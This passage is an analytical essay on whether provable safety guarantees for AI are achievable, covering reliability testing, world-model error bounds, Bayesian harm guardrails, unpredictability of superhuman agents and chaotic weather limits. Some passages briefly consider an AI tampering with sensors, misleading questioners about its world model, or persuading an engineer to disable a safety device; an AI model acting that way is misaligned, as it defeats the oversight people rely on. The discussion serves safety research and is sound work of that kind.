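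Correcting the model after each surprise helps, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system whose faults engineers fixed as they appeared. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next one was 289 time units, and testing had already lasted 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the mean was 1,054 units, and testing had lasted 70 times that long. Common faults appear early, so those that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution. A world model probably improves in much the same way, with common errors corrected in the first few years and rare ones remaining. A correction can also introduce a new mistake, and the only way to rule this out by observation is another long run without errors.

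Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now practical. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment can be trusted. Simulated tests cannot help with ε, because a simulator of the grid is itself a world model. Running it for a billion simulated hours can expose faults in the controller, but not differences between the simulator and the grid.

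Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who claims very high reliability after a feasible amount of testing must have started with strong prior beliefs, and that these beliefs need a scientific foundation. Physics can provide one for some parts of the grid. Physicists have tested the laws that govern a heated wire in many other settings, so the operator only needs to check the metal, the diameter and the cooling, not collect 28 years of data from one transmission line. Engineers can also add a safety margin, because a little more current makes the wire only a little hotter. Software doesn't change gradually in this way, and a single unusual input can make it fail completely.

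No comparable law covers customers' behaviour or attackers' plans, so someone has to judge that the model will be wrong less than once in a million steps without having observed anywhere near a million relevant steps. A good record on earlier projects adds limited support. By another formula in the 1993 paper, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a method succeed ten times out of ten should give it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time. British nuclear regulators responded to this kind of uncertainty in their guidelines of the early 1990s by barring anyone from assuming that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it was built.

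### Making the model wider

Another way to reduce ε is to let the model allow more. If it allows every future that can happen, it is a sound overapproximation and ε is zero. The price appears in the other half of the guarantee. Let δ be the highest probability of a violation that the verifier finds anywhere within the model. Then

P(violation within n steps) ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Widening the model lowers ε, but it can only raise δ or leave it unchanged. A model that allows everything has an ε of zero and, if a violation is possible, a δ of one. A model is useful only if both numbers are small.

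Consider a wind farm running at its full output of 300 megawatts, with 100 megawatts of other capacity in reserve. Suppose its output can in fact fall by at most 40 megawatts in five minutes. A model with this limit is enough to prove that the reserve covers the next two five-minute steps. But the model allows a further fall of 40 megawatts at every step, so after eight steps, or 40 minutes, it allows any output from zero to 300 megawatts. That bound is still true, but the operator already knew it from the wind farm's rating. Eight maximum falls in a row may never happen in practice, but the verifier cannot rule them out unless someone adds an assumption to the model that excludes them, and that assumption might be wrong.

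An imprecise probability model falls between a nondeterministic model, like the wind farm model, and an ordinary probability model. It uses a set of probability distributions, and the verifier takes the worst one for each question. Suppose experts agree only that the chance of a dangerous drop in wind is between 0.01 and 1 percent per step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such drop in a day is between 3 and 94 percent. Even if the experts are right, that range is too wide for the operator to plan a day's reserves.

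Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes using imprecise probability, or its infra-Bayesian relative, to combine known probabilities with plain ignorance. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision associated with Vanessa Kosoy, each hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. For example, a hypothesis might specify how a transmission line heats up but not who switches on a kettle. This makes it easier for some hypothesis to be true of the real grid, but it does not make the worst case milder, so the guarantee is still weak if the hypothesis leaves open what matters.

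### Choosing the most worrying plausible theory

An AI system could consider many precise theories instead of writing one wide model, and learn from data which theories are plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on harm for such a system. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it to a posterior probability by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Before each action, a guardrail calculates a cautious estimate of the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

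Suppose an operator wants to overload a transmission line for an hour and has three theories about its condition.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the line fails | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The line is sound | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| The line is worn | 9.99% | 1% | 0.000999 |
| The line is cracked | 0.01% | 60% | 0.00006 |

The last column adds up to the ordinary Bayesian estimate, a 0.2 percent chance of failure. If the line is worn, the true chance is five times as high.

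One of the theorems covers independent observations from a fixed source. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, then uses that theory's estimate of harm. In this example it picks "worn", which gives 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the chosen theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, because the posterior of the true theory approaches one, so any theory with a larger product must predict more harm. But the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. If the line is really cracked and the evidence does not yet show it, 1 percent is far too low.

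The other main theorem drops the assumption of independent data, which fails once an AI system's actions affect the data it sees. The proof relies on evidence rarely counting heavily against the true theory. For any δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory always stays above δ times its prior. The guardrail therefore ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it kept. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never too low, at any time or for any action.

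This rule is safe because it takes very unlikely theories into account. If the least likely of the three theories has a prior of one in a thousand and the operator wants 99 percent confidence, α must be below 10⁻⁵. "Cracked" then stays in the set and the estimate is 60 percent. With α at 0.01, the guardrail drops "cracked" and the estimate falls to 1 percent, but the theorem no longer applies.

Both theorems assume that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero. In a way this replaces ε with another number that nobody can measure. If the operator never thought of the possibility that someone has tampered with the line's sensors, no amount of data will raise its probability. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, which averages how badly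 a theory predicts the observations. A theory can predict very well on average and still be wrong about an overload that occurs once in ten years.

Data may also fail to separate two theories of harm. Suppose the true theory predicts when harm occurs and its rival predicts when the sensors record harm. As long as the sensors work, both make the same predictions, so evidence never favours the true one. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories. If the true theory also counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

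Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a small game. In each round, a program chooses one of ten slot-machine arms, whose rewards depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits. There are 1,024 possible strings, all equally likely at first, and each serves as a theory. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. Each game lasts at most 25 rounds, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

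With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so few games ended in an explosion but the program earned little. With α close to one, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. It also usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as the ordinary Bayesian average. For this game, the theorem gives no guarantee once α exceeds 1/1,024, although in practice the guardrail underestimated danger less often than the theorem allows. Even a guardrail given the true string let many games end in explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10 percent per action. Taking a 10 percent risk 25 times gives a 93 percent chance of an explosion, since the chance of avoiding one is (1 − 0.1)²⁵, or about 7 percent.

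This test was very favourable because the true theory was on a short list and a computer could calculate the probabilities exactly. Modelling a power grid would require a far longer list, and a neural network would have to approximate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit overcaution, how to correct for the network's errors, and what to do when no single theory is right about everything.

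### Do useful overapproximations exist?

Dickson and Ammann disagree about how much of this will work outside small games and well-understood machines. Dickson objects that proofs cover only a rough approximation of the world, and only for short periods. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ partly answers this objection, because a guarantee about an approximation carries over to the world if someone knows how often the approximation fails. But Dickson's point about short periods still holds, since the bound falls as the number of steps n grows. A model that is wrong once in 10,000 steps supports a good guarantee for a day, but not a useful one for a year.

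Dickson also objects that a proof would need complete data about the starting state, but Ammann points out that a bound does not. An operator who knows that a transformer is between 30 and 40 degrees can have the verifier cover the whole range. This approach seems right for transformers, which settle towards a temperature set by their load and the weather. In a chaotic system, the range of possible states grows quickly, so the approach works only over short horizons.

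Dickson's hardest objection to answer is that the most serious threats from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, which are too complex to model. Ammann replies that a model can often leave out most of the detail. The example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play entirely in simulation. The engineers used three extra springs to represent the hardest part to simulate, the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The robot beat most of the people it was designed to play against.

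The robot is good evidence that a crude model can be useful, but weak evidence that such a model can support a guarantee. As Ammann acknowledges, nobody has certified how far the three-spring model can deviate from the real rubber. A player who misjudges one ball in fifty can still win the match, but that one error would break a guarantee of never missing. The robot's makers could also easily compare the simulation with as many real shots as they liked, which nobody can do for blackouts or epidemics.

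Ammann suggests a runtime monitor to catch the robot's modelling errors. Hatfield-Dodds, replying in the comments, calls monitoring an excellent idea but says that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is too strong, because if a guarantee depends on ε, there is still reason to watch for the cases included in ε. A bridge engineer can trust a load calculation and still inspect the bridge for rust. Hatfield-Dodds's objection to the word "guarantee" is stronger, because the word suggests more than a bound that rests on an expert's guess at ε.

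In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spend time on threat modelling than on formal verification. Threat modelling means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem. Ammann defends formal models on the grounds that others can at least check their assumptions. The two activities overlap a good deal, since a threat nobody thought of will also be missing from the formal model.

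Another commenter asked Ammann for a sound overapproximation of human psychology. In reply, someone proposed that no message shorter than some number of bits, N, can manipulate a person. This might well be true for a small enough N, but the proposer conceded that nobody knows a good value, and a value low enough to be obviously safe would prevent the AI system from explaining anything. Ammann's own scheme would limit an AI system to one bit per question by requiring a proof that its answer is the only correct one, so the system could only give that answer or decline.

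Ammann also quotes a more general objection from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". A proof would need a perfect account of what the model's makers do not know, which Dietterich considers impossible. ε has to include the probability of events that nobody has imagined, and that probability cannot be worked out from a list of known hazards. This is a strong objection to any claim of having proved a small ε for a city, but it does not rule out a proof about a fuse or a transmission line, where physics limits what can happen.

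*Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) treats safety as continual redesign, in which engineers look for anomalies and near misses as early signs of unforeseen failures. On a power grid, a near miss might be a minute when the frequency almost left its limits for reasons outside the model. Near misses are far more common than blackouts, so operators can learn from them without waiting decades. But each redesign restarts the model's track record, so an operator who corrects the model every month for ten years will probably end up with a better model but only a month of evidence about it.

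## Predicting an agent more capable than its modellers

A grid operator who corrects the world model after every surprise will learn a lot about wind and demand. The operator must also predict the AI dispatcher's orders, which may be hard if the dispatcher is better at the job than the people who model it. Some writers infer that nobody can guarantee anything about a superintelligence. Others conclude almost the opposite, that an AI capable enough to be dangerous would show that accurate models of the world are possible.

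### Moves, results and side effects

When the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its programmers could not reliably predict its next move. If they could have, they would have been able to play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. As a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes more confident that it will win, even though its next move gets harder to predict. Writers on AI call this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who described how hard it is to write about minds greater than one's own.

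Confidence that Deep Blue will win comes from knowing that it selects moves by how much they improve its chances of winning, not from a list of its likely moves. Suppose you give a probability to each of the 20 legal opening moves, and do the same at every later turn. Your forecast for any single turn would be the same for a second player who draws moves at random from your probabilities, but you would expect that player to lose. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder when the random player makes it, whereas Deep Blue has probably found something you missed if it makes such a move.

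In chess, only the result matters. On a power grid, the operator may want to predict the dispatcher's actions (which station it will turn up at six o'clock), the intended result (a steady frequency) and the side effects. For example, the dispatcher might keep the frequency steady by draining a reservoir that supplies a town with drinking water. If the dispatcher is more capable, the operator has more reason to expect a steady frequency, but no more reason to expect a full reservoir unless the dispatcher's goal includes one. The operator may have less reason to expect a full reservoir, because a more capable dispatcher can find options that a weaker one would miss.

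Side effects matter most for safety because an AI system's ability does not by itself prevent them. A specification like "nobody is harmed" is almost entirely about side effects. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a warning that a superintelligent system could find plans "with side-effects that go against our interests", such as taking control of resources that people wanted for something else.

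People may also fail to imagine some of the strategies available to an AI system. The online reference work Arbital calls such a system cognitively uncontainable. Its page *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a strong form, in which the system uses facts that people don't know, so they would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. For example, someone in the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to do it.

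An unexpected strategy is a problem for a guarantee if it works through something the world model leaves out. An unexpected order to a power station is much less of a problem, because a proof can cover every order the dispatcher can give.

Greater intelligence does not always make an agent unpredictable. Anyone who knows basic tic-tac-toe strategy can draw against a perfect player, if that player can only place marks on the board. A machine that could also turn its circuits into a radio transmitter and pay a bystander to punch its opponent would have moves that are not in the rules. Conversely, as Arbital points out, an AI system that is less capable than a person overall can still be surprising if it searches among options that people find hard to explore.

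### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues by contradiction that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals.

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
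4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The move from the second step to the third is doubtful. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that someone could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its calculations on paper. This would take an absurd amount of time, but the person could do it without becoming any better at chess. Arbital's version of the principle covers only predictions made without the help of a machine. Yampolskiy's proof lacks this condition and needs it, because engineers who have the dispatcher's program can run a copy to see what order it would give for any input.

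With a copy of the dispatcher, the engineers can predict its next order from the current grid readings alone. To predict tomorrow's orders, they also need a world model that predicts tomorrow's readings, which depend on the weather, the customers and the dispatcher's earlier orders. They also have to keep the prediction from the dispatcher, because a dispatcher that sees it could be built to do the opposite, as in Wolpert's theorem.

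The first step assumes that the person can predict every decision, including the hardest. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being as good at chess. So even if the proof works for unaided people, most of a superintelligence's decisions could still be predictable. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. The 2020 paper also grants that people can fully verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code.

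Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This does not follow from the proof. A verifier does not need to know which orders the dispatcher will give if it can show that every order allowed by a filter is acceptable. Arbital makes a similar point about an agent that designs its own successor. The agent must approve the design without knowing the successor's exact actions, so it has to reason in general terms, such as "whatever action it takes, …". Perfect safety may still be impossible for other reasons, including model error.

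The 2019 paper also collects other writers' views on what would remain predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests working out which values a superintelligence will have, since it would have great power to make the world conform to them. This predicts the result the superintelligence intends, and it requires knowing those values. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. For example, chemistry gives good reason to believe that no agent, however smart, can turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

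Exclusions are well suited to guarantees, but they are only as reliable as the science behind them. Human psychology has no laws as firm as those of chemistry, and discoveries about how to exploit it have often been surprising. Proving that an AI system cannot talk an engineer into disabling a safety device would be much harder than proving that it cannot make gold.

### World models inside capable agents

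Critics object to guarantees on the grounds that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough, for instance because of chaos. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that makes complicated plans and carries them out very reliably. If AI can be that dangerous, they argue, it must be possible to create sufficiently accurate world models.

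*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, supports part of this argument. It proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to. The theorem contradicts Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that "the world is its own best model" and that intelligent behaviour can come from perceiving and acting without any internal representation.

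The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. The agent can always see the current state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that a certain action in one state leads to another state, then anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ with

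|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

In this method, the questioner offers the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a switch closes a circuit 70 percent of the time, and the questioner does not know this. The agent must operate the switch ten times, aiming for either at most k successes or more than k, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If k is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65 percent chance of being achieved. If k is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62 percent chance. An optimal agent therefore changes its choice when k reaches 7, and the questioner divides 7 by 10 to estimate the switch's success rate as 0.7.

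With ten attempts, n is 21 and the formula bounds the error at 0.14, although this estimate happens to be exact. With 1,000 attempts, the error is at most about 0.014. An agent only half as successful as the best possible agent on goals of that length would still reveal the probability to within about 0.02.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's assumption about success rates did not hold. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

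*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot see the full state. The result holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals have no time limit and the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first choice. To make that first choice, it only has to know one probability and do the arithmetic.

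That makes the result weaker evidence of a rich understanding of the world than it first appears. Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, and may also fail if reaching a goal slowly counts for less than reaching it quickly. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav prove a version for goals about what the agent observes, but they assume that the environment can be reset so that a questioner can probe the agent repeatedly, which is impossible for a system like a national power grid.

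### From a capable agent to a guarantee

Even without those extensions, the theorem applies to agents that are good at many goals, and a dangerous agent may only need to be good at one. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much someone with no prior knowledge of an environment would learn from a policy that is optimal for a single reward. In bits, it is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of that environment needs 1,900 probabilities. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need to learn the probabilities.

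The theorem's assumptions also fit poorly with the outcomes people most want to prevent. It assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible outcomes such as deaths and destroyed equipment. It also assumes fixed probabilities, which rules out customers who change their habits and attackers who learn.

Rare events are also hard to estimate. If an action has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a fault, the estimate of that chance could be off by as much as the chance itself, even with an optimal agent and 1,000 attempts. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn such unlikely transitions. A guarantee about the grid, however, depends on probabilities of about one in a million. By their formula, estimating a probability that small to within 10 percent would take an agent that is competent at goals with about 200 million sub-goals.

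Even if an accurate model exists, it may exist only inside the agent. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting it and using it for safety, and note that its accuracy increases with the agent's abilities. But their method produces a table of probabilities for states that someone has already listed, and a grid has far too many states for such a table. The method also relies on the agent pursuing the test goals competently. If an agent deliberately made misleading choices, people who did not already know the true probabilities might not notice.

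Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, describe a similar gap in driverless cars. A car needs some model of its surroundings to drive effectively, but assurance requires that model to be accurate. Much of the model comes from machine learning, and engineers who take what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective say nobody can assure its accuracy.

An agent can also succeed by correcting itself as it goes. A burglar who has never seen a house's floor plan can find the safe by trying one door after another, but a verifier that has to approve the route in advance needs to know what is behind each door. An agent that checks the grid after every step can likewise succeed with a model that is wrong about one step in 100. At the same error rate, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ gives a guarantee of only about 6 percent for a whole day. Safety controllers can use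 feedback too, if a mistake leaves them time to react.

The most important difference is that causing harm takes one workable plan, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI system might adopt. Someone who wants to black out a city can target a part of the grid they understand and ignore the rest. If each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of success, five attempts give a 97 percent chance of at least one blackout. A model that is right about half of all plans would be very useful to this attacker but almost useless to a verifier. Restricting the AI system's outputs reduces the number of plans a verifier has to cover, so proofs about filters and approved lists are much easier.

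If an AI system reliably achieves many different goals in some domain, then the domain has regularities that can be learned, and it is hard to argue that the domain is impossible to model in principle. Richens and colleagues also infer from the theorem that where nobody can feasibly learn how the environment works, no agent is guaranteed to succeed at long tasks unless it learns along the way. An environment too unpredictable for a long-term guarantee would therefore also make long, elaborate plans unreliable, but it would offer much less protection against short, destructive ones.

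### Assumptions behind every method

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. If no model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, presumably no other method can ensure it either.

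Anyone who rejects world models but expects the same assurance from testing has to assume that there will be no serious distribution shift. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its public release. An off switch also depends on assumptions, such as that someone will notice the problem in time. Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. That objection applies in some form to testing and off switches too.

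But some methods rest on fewer assumptions than others. Relying on a fuse requires far fewer than proving that nobody will be harmed. The reply shows that every method of assurance depends on assumptions, but not that any particular world model is accurate, or that building one is the best way to reduce risk when no guarantee is available. A test programme that finds half of a system's faults is useful even though it guarantees nothing. A proof based on a false model could do harm if the operator removes other safeguards because of it.

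Making assumptions explicit has practical value, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. This is good evidence that explicit models can make a technology much safer even when the models are imperfect. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because engineers could study the bridges that collapsed, and the loads on a bridge are not chosen by something that understands the bridge better than its designers do.

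## How far ahead physical systems can be predicted

Better theory made bridges safer partly because a small error in estimating a bridge's load causes only a small error in calculating the stress in its beams. In a chaotic system, however, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially, so a forecast eventually becomes useless even if the forecaster knows the laws of motion perfectly. This limit applies both to a superintelligence and to the people who model it.

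### The horizon formula

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast small errors grow in a chaotic system. An error of size d₀ in the starting state grows after time t to about

d(t) = d₀ e^(λt).

A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance D. Setting d(T) equal to D and solving for T gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(D / d₀).

How far ahead a system can be predicted grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so every tenfold improvement in accuracy adds the same amount of time. Heninger and Johnson (2023) call these "logarithmic returns" in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. In weather forecasting, errors of today's size double roughly every day, so halving the starting error extends the forecast by about one day. If errors of every size grew at that rate, measurements a thousand times more accurate would add about ten days, and a million times more accurate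 about twenty.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how far ahead a simplified pinball machine can be predicted. A ball moves without friction between three round discs, each with radius R = 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. Two possible paths towards a disc, a tiny distance d apart, meet its curved surface at slightly different points, where the angle of the surface differs by at least d/R. A bounce doubles that difference, so the paths leave in directions at least 2d/R apart. After another 5 cm, the distance between them is at least 2Ld/R, or five times the original distance.

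The Lyapunov exponent is therefore at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. At that rate, if a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error reaches 2 cm after 3.3 bounces. An instrument a million times more precise, accurate to 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about the width of an atom, would extend the prediction horizon by only 8.6 bounces, to 11.9.

Heninger puts the ultimate limit at about 12 bounces. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, and Heninger assumes that this starts to matter at the width of an atom. For a heavy ball, that width is probably too large. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre per second, the smallest error the principle allows by the next disc is about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which alone would put the limit near 22 bounces. Vibrating atoms in the discs would probably spoil the forecast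 sooner. The correction matters little in practice, since making the error ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces.

Heninger's calculation limits what anyone can forecast, but it doesn't establish a limit on how well someone can play by continually correcting the ball. Heninger infers such a limit for any intelligence, because a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan. Yet Heninger acknowledges that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps, avoiding the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. One of the replies to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* reports that experts can keep a ball in play for days. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that Heninger's argument would also rule out successful planning by humans.

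### Lorenz's stronger claim

The horizon formula sets no limit on how far ahead a forecaster can predict. Quantum effects aside, measuring five times more precisely always gains another bounce. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some fluids do have a limit. Two states of such a fluid that differed slightly would become completely different within a finite time, and shrinking the initial difference could not extend that time beyond a fixed maximum. The fluid would follow exact laws, but no observer could distinguish it from one that is partly random.

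The reason is that errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from weather features 500 km across to features 1,000 km across. It takes two days to spread from 250 to 500 km, one day from 125 to 250 km, and so on, halving each time. Even an error in the smallest eddy then reaches the 1,000 km storms within

4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 days.

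Observing everything down to 125 km secures seven of those days, and all further improvements together can add only one.

In Lorenz's theory, the sum is finite, and so a limit exists, if the fluid's energy falls from large motions to small ones more slowly than the inverse cube of the wavenumber (the number of waves per kilometre). If energy falls faster, there may be no limit. In the real atmosphere, it falls at about the inverse cube for large motions and more slowly for motions smaller than about 400 km, so the small motions are the likely source of a limit.

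The main objection to Lorenz's model, given in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution that does not suit it. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) uses two-dimensional equations to argue that interactions among many small motions can make large ones more predictable. Lorenz (1975) accepted that the theory shows that predictability must decay but not how fast, so meteorologists need simulations to estimate the rate.

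### The two-week limit for weather

Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated the limit in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2018), using the European weather centre's operational model, which had a 9 km grid. They ran ten forecasts from each of six starting dates, with starting states that differed by about as much as today's measurement errors. After 10 to 12 days, the forecasts resembled each other no more than randomly chosen weather for the season. When they cut the starting differences to a tenth, the forecasts took 14 to 15 days to diverge that far.

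One of the periods included a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016. A forecast made 15 days ahead missed it. A second forecast, from an almost identical starting state, predicted slightly warm weather there and extreme cold across most of the United States.

The growth of the errors closely fitted a simple equation. If E is the forecast error as a fraction of its maximum, then

dE/dt = (αE + β)(1 − E).

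Here α is the rate at which errors in large weather systems grow, and β is the error that small-scale processes such as thunderclouds keep adding. While E is small, the last factor is close to one, and the time for the error to grow from E₀ to a tolerance D is

T ≈ (1/α) ln[(D + β/α) / (E₀ + β/α)].

This reduces to the Lyapunov formula when β is zero. If β is above zero, reducing E₀ far below β/α adds almost no prediction time. When Zhang and colleagues set the starting error in their fitted equation to 10⁻¹⁰, the curve hardly differed from the one for a tenth of today's error. They estimate that reducing the error beyond that tenth might extend forecasts by only hours or even minutes.

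Small features become unpredictable much earlier. The limit is under three days for features smaller than 200 km and under ten days for those smaller than 1,000 km. A grid operator may learn a week ahead that a storm system is likely, but not which wind farm a squall will hit.

The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answered that model errors are irrelevant to a limit that assumes a perfect model. That follows from the definition, but the estimate of the limit still comes from imperfect models. Zhang and colleagues accept that better models could change the estimate. If anything, they expect better models to shorten it, because those models would include more small-scale instabilities.

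Useful weather forecasts reached about ten days ahead in 2018, up from seven days three decades earlier, and there was still room for improvement. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in large features, which better observations can reduce, may often limit regional forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest scales.

### AI models without a butterfly effect

Neural networks trained on past weather now match or beat physics-based models at many forecasting tasks. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of global weather that combines observations with a physical model. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether one of these networks, Pangu-Weather, reproduces the growth of tiny errors. They compared it with ICON, a physics-based model.

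When the starting states differed by about as much as today's measurement errors, forecasts diverged at similar rates in both models. Selz and Craig then made the starting differences a thousand times smaller. In ICON, the differences grew extremely fast at first, as Lorenz's theory predicts. In Pangu-Weather, they grew about as slowly as before, and after three days they had about 100,000 times less energy than in ICON. If Pangu-Weather were right about this, people could forecast the weather as far ahead as they liked by measuring it more precisely.

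Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used another network, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecast with the weather that actually followed. They then calculated how small changes to the starting temperatures and winds would affect the forecast's errors, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce those errors. The error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

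In 61 cases, they optimised over 32 days. Forecasters usually call a forecast useful while its predicted departures from normal weather correlate with the real ones at 0.6 or higher. By that standard, these forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method uses the actual outcome to adjust the starting state. The long horizon may also be partly a property of GraphCast, which lacks the butterfly effect. If tiny errors do not grow rapidly in a network, a carefully chosen starting state can keep its forecast close to the observed weather for weeks, even if the real atmosphere would not follow the same path from that state. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. This suggests that much of the adjustment had compensated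 for GraphCast's faults.

Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts followed the real atmosphere, not a simulated one. The starting state also contained only about 1.6 percent as many numbers as the month of weather it had to reproduce, which makes the result harder to explain as fitting. They think small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather systems, in which case it is correct for the networks to leave out the rapid growth of those errors. The evidence would be much stronger if their starting states also improved month-long forecasts in a physics-based model, a test they suggest for future work.

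Two studies from 2026 weaken the case that the networks' long horizons reflect a property of the atmosphere. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI models and found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. GraphCast did show a limit of 15 to 17 days, compared with 12 to 13 days for ICON, but GraphCast's limit came from numerical noise in the computation. In two other models, the rapid error growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

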